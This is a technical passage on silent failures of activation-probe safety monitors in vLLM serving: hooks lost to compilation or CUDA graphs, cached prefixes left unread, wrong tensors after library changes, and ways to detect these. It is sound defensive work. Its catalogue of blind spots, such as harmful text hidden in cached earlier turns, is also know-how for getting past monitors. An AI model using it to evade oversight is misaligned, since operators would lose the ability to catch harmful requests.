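Choosing instrumentation points in advance also makes the engine take longer to start. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's startup time, found that the time to record CUDA graphs grows linearly with model size and with the number of batch sizes. An operator who changes a frozen set of hooks has to record the graphs again.

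OrigaMI reduces the need for restarts. The operator installs all the monitors that might be useful before vLLM records its graphs, then turns them on or off for individual requests. Blum and colleagues found no measurable overhead from inactive monitors.

Inactive monitors' buffers would normally occupy memory, because a CUDA graph always uses the same addresses. OrigaMI keeps the addresses but lets the KV cache use the physical memory behind them until the operator turns the monitor on. The operator still has to choose where monitors can go before starting the engine, but can include more places without losing speed or memory while those monitors are idle.

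## How a monitor can read nothing, or the wrong thing, without an error

Operators can easily miss a broken monitor, because a probe that receives no data raises no flags, and a probe that receives the wrong data still returns scores. Flexible hooks and designed hook points can both fail this way. Many of these faults come from features that speed up serving, such as compilation, CUDA graphs and caching.

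### Hooks that never run

#### Hooks added after compilation

Early versions of `torch.compile` ran the model normally but never called the hooks on its modules. In version 2.14, the compiler traces hooks along with the rest of the model, but by default only those installed before compilation take effect, as Constable explains. PyTorch doesn't yet warn users who add a hook later, though a warning is on the developers' to-do list.

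PyTorch misses hooks added after compilation because of how it decides whether to reuse a compiled graph. While tracing, the compiler makes assumptions about the model and its input, such as the input's shape. It stores each assumption as a guard, checks the guards before every run, and recompiles if none of its stored graphs fits. *Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025) prints the guards for a small model. One covers the constant `eps` in the normalisation module, so changing `eps` makes PyTorch recompile, but none covers the module's hooks. If the user adds a hook there, every guard still passes, and PyTorch runs the old graph without the new hook.

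PyTorch's developers left these guards out to save time. The setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` is `True` by default, and setting it to `False` makes PyTorch recompile whenever the hooks change. Constable warns that the extra guards slow the model down, but gives no figure. Jain measured about 0.9 ms per call for all the guards of a deeply nested test model, and hook guards would add to such a total. If the hooks change often, a function may also reach PyTorch's default limit of eight recompilations, after which PyTorch stops compiling it and runs any new case in eager mode.

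The setting may not help in an engine whose developers remove guards for speed. PyTorch has filters that do this, including one that drops the guards on all modules and cut Jain's 0.9 ms to almost nothing. PyTorch labels these filters unsafe because an outdated graph can keep running and give wrong results without an error.

A late hook can also work for some requests and not for others. PyTorch keeps several compiled graphs for one function and uses the first whose guards pass. Suppose it has a graph for batches of 4 when the operator adds a hook. The first batch of 8 fails the shape guard, so PyTorch traces the model again, this time with the hook. The monitor could then read batches of 8 but not batches of 4, which still use the old graph. Jain doesn't test this case, but it follows from the mechanism he describes. Conversely, a steering hook that the user removes after compilation can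 keep steering.

"Before compilation" means before the model's first run, because `torch.compile` returns immediately and traces the model only when the program first calls it. AWS Neuron's *Tensor Capture Design* describes a debugging tool for vLLM on Amazon's AI chips that uses this delay. The tool calls `torch.compile`, registers its hooks on the original model, and then runs the warm-up pass that triggers tracing. Developers can also call its `capture_tensor` function inside the model's code. If the tool hasn't set up its storage before the warm-up, the compiler doesn't trace these calls as active code, and they save nothing.

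#### Hooks inside a CUDA graph

A CUDA graph contains only GPU operations. Replaying it doesn't run the model's `forward` function, so PyTorch doesn't call any forward hooks.

A monitor can instead read real activations from the wrong batch, as the `record` function from the first section shows. In its line `saved.append(output.clone())`, `clone` launches a copy kernel and `append` adds the copy to a list. While the engine records the graph, both run, but only the copy kernel becomes part of the graph. Each replay therefore runs the copy kernel but not `append`, and the kernel writes to the same address as before. The list keeps its single entry, which holds the activations of whichever batch ran last.

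The hook also runs often enough at startup to pass a casual test. According to *cudagraph utils*, part of vLLM's source code, vLLM runs the model's Python code twice for each batch size it records, once to warm up and once to record. With eight batch sizes, a hook that counts its own calls reaches 16 before the first user request, and replays never increase the count. These early calls use artificial inputs, which is why AWS Neuron's tool doesn't save anything during the warm-up.

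For this reason, recipes that attach ordinary forward hooks inside vLLM, including vLLM Hook's, use the eager setting to turn CUDA graphs off. An operator who copies a recipe without that setting can end up with a server that starts and answers requests but doesn't run the hook on most of them.

#### Hooks that were never attached or that other code removed

A monitor can also read nothing because its hooks were never attached. In a simplified example by Ko and colleagues, a loop attaches a hook to each module whose name matches a pattern. If the attention blocks have a different name in a new model, the loop attaches nothing and finishes without an error. A developer can catch this with one line of code that compares the number of hooks with the number of layers.

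Other code can remove a working hook. In TransformerLens, a researcher who calls `remove_all_hook_fns()` to clean up after an experiment also removes any probe attached as a temporary hook.

#### Tokens the engine doesn't compute again

Cached prompt prefixes leave tokens unread. Suppose an operator puts the same 1,000 tokens of instructions before every user's message, and the engine reuses its stored results for them. With 200-token messages, a hook receives 1,200 rows on the first request and about 200 on the next.

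Caching the instructions can change a probe's decision even if the cached text is harmless. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 instruction tokens that each score 0 and 200 message tokens that each score 6, and the probe flags an average above 3. Without the cache, the average is 200 × 6 / 1,200 = 1, and the message passes. With the cache, the probe reads only the message tokens, so the average is 6 and it flags the same message.

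The larger danger is that the cached part may contain the harmful text. In a long conversation, the engine may compute only the newest turn, so a request made three turns earlier for help with a weapon doesn't reach the hook again. If a user repeats a long harmful prompt, the hook may read only its last few tokens the second time. The monitor can keep a running score for each conversation or read only the last token, though last-token probes did badly on high-stakes conversations.

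vLLM's own extraction feature deals with the problem at its source. Schmitt-Ulms says that earlier patched versions of vLLM had to turn prefix caching off. The new feature's cache design should keep the hidden states of a shared prefix available too. Chunked prefill, which the design was also meant to support, doesn't work with it, so operators should test the claim about caching. They can send the same prompt twice and check that both files contain the same number of vectors.

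### Hooks that read the wrong tensor

#### The change in version 4.54

Hugging Face's Llama and Qwen layers used to return tuples and now return plain tensors. A probe that reads `output[0]` can keep returning scores after this change, but it now receives only the first prompt's activations. For a batch of 8 prompts of 128 tokens, with 4,096 entries in each token's vector, `output[0]` used to have the shape [8, 128, 4096] and now has the shape [128, 4096].

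A probe with weights `w` might use it like this:

```python
h = output[0]                    # was [8, 128, 4096], now [128, 4096]
scores = (h @ w).mean(dim=-1)    # was 8 scores, now 1
flags[:] = scores > threshold    # 1 result fills all 8 places
```

Every line still runs without an error. The multiplication accepts either shape, and PyTorch copies the single result into all eight places, so every request in the batch gets the first prompt's result.

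The total number of flags doesn't reveal the fault. Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, and the engine serves 16,000 requests in batches of eight. A perfect monitor raises 8 flags. The faulty monitor flags all eight requests in a batch if the first is harmful, and none otherwise. About one of the 2,000 batches starts with a harmful request, so the faulty monitor also raises about 8 flags, but seven of them are wrong and it misses seven harmful requests.

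Writing `h[:, -1, :]` instead would have exposed the change. This expression, which selects the last token of every prompt, requires three dimensions and raises an error on an array with two. Researchers who used it probably saw the error and fixed their code.

The release notes, in the copy published as *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes, none of which mentions what a layer returns. The developers also say there that they moved the handling of hidden states and attention outputs out of the models' code to make it easier to read. The new return type may have been part of that work.

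#### Layers that return two tensors

The same expression, `output[0]`, has another meaning in vLLM. In vLLM's source code, a Llama layer ends like this:

```python
hidden_states = self.mlp(hidden_states)
return hidden_states, residual
```

The layer returns the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream separately instead of adding them, and the next layer's normalisation step receives both. `output[0]` is the feed-forward block's output, and `output[1]` is the residual stream after attention. Their sum is the residual stream at the end of the layer.

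In the earlier example, attention raises an entry of the stream from 7 to 9 and the feed-forward block brings it back to 7. vLLM's layer returns -2 and 9 for that entry. If a developer trained a probe on Hugging Face's residual stream and reads `output[0]` in vLLM, the probe gets -2 instead of 7. The array has the right number of rows and columns, so the probe returns a score without an error.

The same mistake can be built into a tool. AWS Neuron's tool saves only the first tensor that a module returns, so on a layer like this one, it would save the feed-forward output and leave out the residual stream.

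#### Activations from another request

A monitor can read the right tensor and still assign values to the wrong request if it doesn't correctly track which rows in the batch belong to which request. For example, if request A has rows 0 to 4 and request B has rows 5 and 6, a monitor that uses the boundaries from the previous step might assign row 4 to B.

The engine can also generate a few extra tokens past the end of a reply before it stops. According to *vLLM-lens*, the plug-in trims the activations for these tokens, as vLLM trims the tokens themselves. A monitor that doesn't trim the activations might flag a reply because of text the user never received.

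### Faults behind a stable name

A designed set of instrumentation points protects its users from many of these faults, but only if its maintainers update it when the underlying model code changes. Suppose Hugging Face changed its Llama layers to return two tensors, as vLLM's do. If nnterp's maintainers missed the change, `model.layers_output[5]` could return the feed-forward output instead of the residual stream. Users would have less reason to check for the fault than if they had written `output[0]` themselves. It would affect all of them at once, though a single correction would also fix it for everyone.

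Layer numbers can also mislead, because tools may count layers differently. vLLM's extraction feature returns the last layer's output if the user asks for the number equal to the model's total number of layers, which is 36 for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that "20" means the residual stream after 20 layers. TransformerLens counts from 0, so `blocks.20.hook_resid_post` is the stream after 21 layers. A developer who copies the number from one tool to the other would read the neighbouring layer. The activations there are often similar enough that a probe still seems to work, but less accurately. TransformerBridge has two naming systems, which create more chances to pick the wrong place.

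Even when an interface works correctly, a default setting can leave data out. For example, vLLM's feature for saving hidden states omits generated tokens by default. The feature also lets a client choose the output file, but only if the operator has allowed this. Otherwise, vLLM logs a warning and saves the file somewhere else. A monitor that reads from the requested path would then find no file, or an old one.

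### Checks and what they catch

#### Tests when the model loads

Each of nnterp's four load-time tests catches a different kind of fault:

- **Shapes.** This test would catch the change in version 4.54 even with a single prompt, because [128, 4096] has one dimension too few.
- **Attention weights.** Checking that they sum to 1 catches a name attached to the scores before the softmax.
- **Interventions.** Checking that a changed activation affects the output catches a name attached to a copy, or to a value that the model doesn't use.
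- **Skipped layers.** Skipping layers must "preserve causality", in Dumas's words. This probably catches layers that the library has put in the wrong order.

None of the four tests would catch a monitor that reads `output[0]` in vLLM as the residual stream. `output[0]` is the feed-forward output, which has the same shape as the residual stream, and changing it also changes the model's output. The tests also run before the model starts serving, so they can't catch a hook that another program removes later.

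#### A reference run

A developer can find a wrong tensor by comparing the model's activations with those from a trusted version, and AWS Neuron has a tool for this. It saves the output of each chosen module, and the developer compares these outputs in order with those from a run on a CPU. The fault begins at the first module whose outputs differ. If the two runs split the model between processors differently, the developer has to match up the pieces by hand.

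A difference between 7 and 7.03 is probably rounding, but the gap between 7 and -2 is too large for that. The reference also has to obtain its activation independently, because if both versions use the same faulty line of code, they will give the same wrong value.

#### Known inputs

Once the engine is serving, the operator can regularly send it a few harmful and harmless prompts whose correct scores are on record. Messenger's scanner for weakened safety training suggests that this can be quick. It runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. For each concept, the scanner computes

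separation = (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) / *σ*

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average scores of the harmful and harmless prompts, and *σ* is the typical spread of scores within each group. It can compare the result with a stored baseline.

For example, averages of 6 and 2 with a spread of 1 give a separation of 4. If a probe on the wrong tensor produced averages of 3 and 2.5 with the same spread, the separation would fall to 0.5.

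A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a GPU, and a second scan of the same model gives identical numbers. Messenger's estimates vary a lot with the choice of prompts, so they are an uncertain measure of a model's safety. This variation matters much less when an operator repeats the same prompts and looks only for a change. In a live engine, the operator would also need to allow for small differences between scans, because other requests in the batch can affect rounding.

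The test requests must resemble real traffic. A harmful prompt sent alone would get the right score despite the fault in version 4.54, so the operator should batch it with other prompts. At a random position in a batch of eight, it has a 1 in 8 chance of coming first and hiding the fault. The chance that three such tests all miss the fault is (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. Some tests also need a reply long enough to check decode. Because the test prompts repeat, the operator also has to keep them out of the prefix cache, or most of their tokens will never reach the hook.

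Testing with known inputs is a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

#### Counting

A count can cover every request. If a monitor reads 4 layers and the prompt has 8,192 tokens, it must receive

4 × 8,192 = 32,768 vectors

The count is 24,576 if one layer is missing and 28,672 if 1,024 tokens are in the prefix cache. The expected count has to come from a source other than the hook, such as the engine's record of the tokens it charged for.

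The model normally doesn't process the last token it generates, so a 500-token reply adds 499 vectors per layer. With an 8,192-token prompt and four monitored layers, the total should be 4 × (8,192 + 499) = 34,764 vectors. A monitor that received only 32,768 would have missed the whole reply. If the operator lets DMI-Lib drop requests under load, the monitor should count the dropped requests separately.

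A probe on the GPU can count the vectors it scores and send the total to the CPU with the score. The counts will still match if the monitor swaps two requests of the same length, so the operator should also compare token numbers where they are available, as in vLLM's files.

The next table shows which faults each check should catch if the operator runs the middle two on the deployed engine:

| Fault | Load-time tests | Reference run | Known inputs | Counts |
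|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook added after compilation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cached prefix left unread | No | If a prompt repeats | If a prompt repeats | Yes |
| `output[0]` since version 4.54 | Yes | With several prompts | With several prompts | Yes |
| `output[0]` in vLLM | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Activations credited to the wrong request | No | With several requests | With several requests | If the lengths differ |

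Counts are the easiest way to find missing data, while a reference run most reliably reveals a wrong tensor. An operator who can run only two checks should probably choose these, and repeat the reference run after every software update.

### When a check fails

A monitor should be able to return three results: flagged, not flagged, and not read. A missing score must never become a score of 0. This is an easy mistake, because a line such as `scores.get(request_id, 0)` treats every unread request as harmless.

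If the count is wrong for a single request, the engine can hold the reply while another classifier checks the text. This works only if the monitor counts while the reply is being generated, because by the end the user has already seen the text. The other classifier may not be able to handle all the traffic. In Anthropic's system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so sending everything there would multiply that stage's load by about 18.

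If the check on known inputs fails, the operator should take that copy of the engine out of service and send its traffic to the other copies. A restart may be enough if another program has removed the hook. If an update has changed what a layer returns, a restart won't help, and the operator has to go back to the earlier version or correct the hook.

Any request since the last successful check may also have gone unread. At 16 requests per second and one check every ten minutes, the operator would have to rescore up to 9,600 requests, which is possible only if it has kept their text.

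The hardest decision is whether to keep answering users when no working monitor is left. If replies continue, an attacker gains by breaking the monitor, but if they stop, the same attack takes the service offline. Stopping is probably the better choice for a monitor that screens for help with biological weapons, at least for the topics it covers, but it would be absurd for one that only gathers statistics. Operators should make this decision before a fault occurs, and then remove a hook from a test copy of the engine to check that the alarm goes off.
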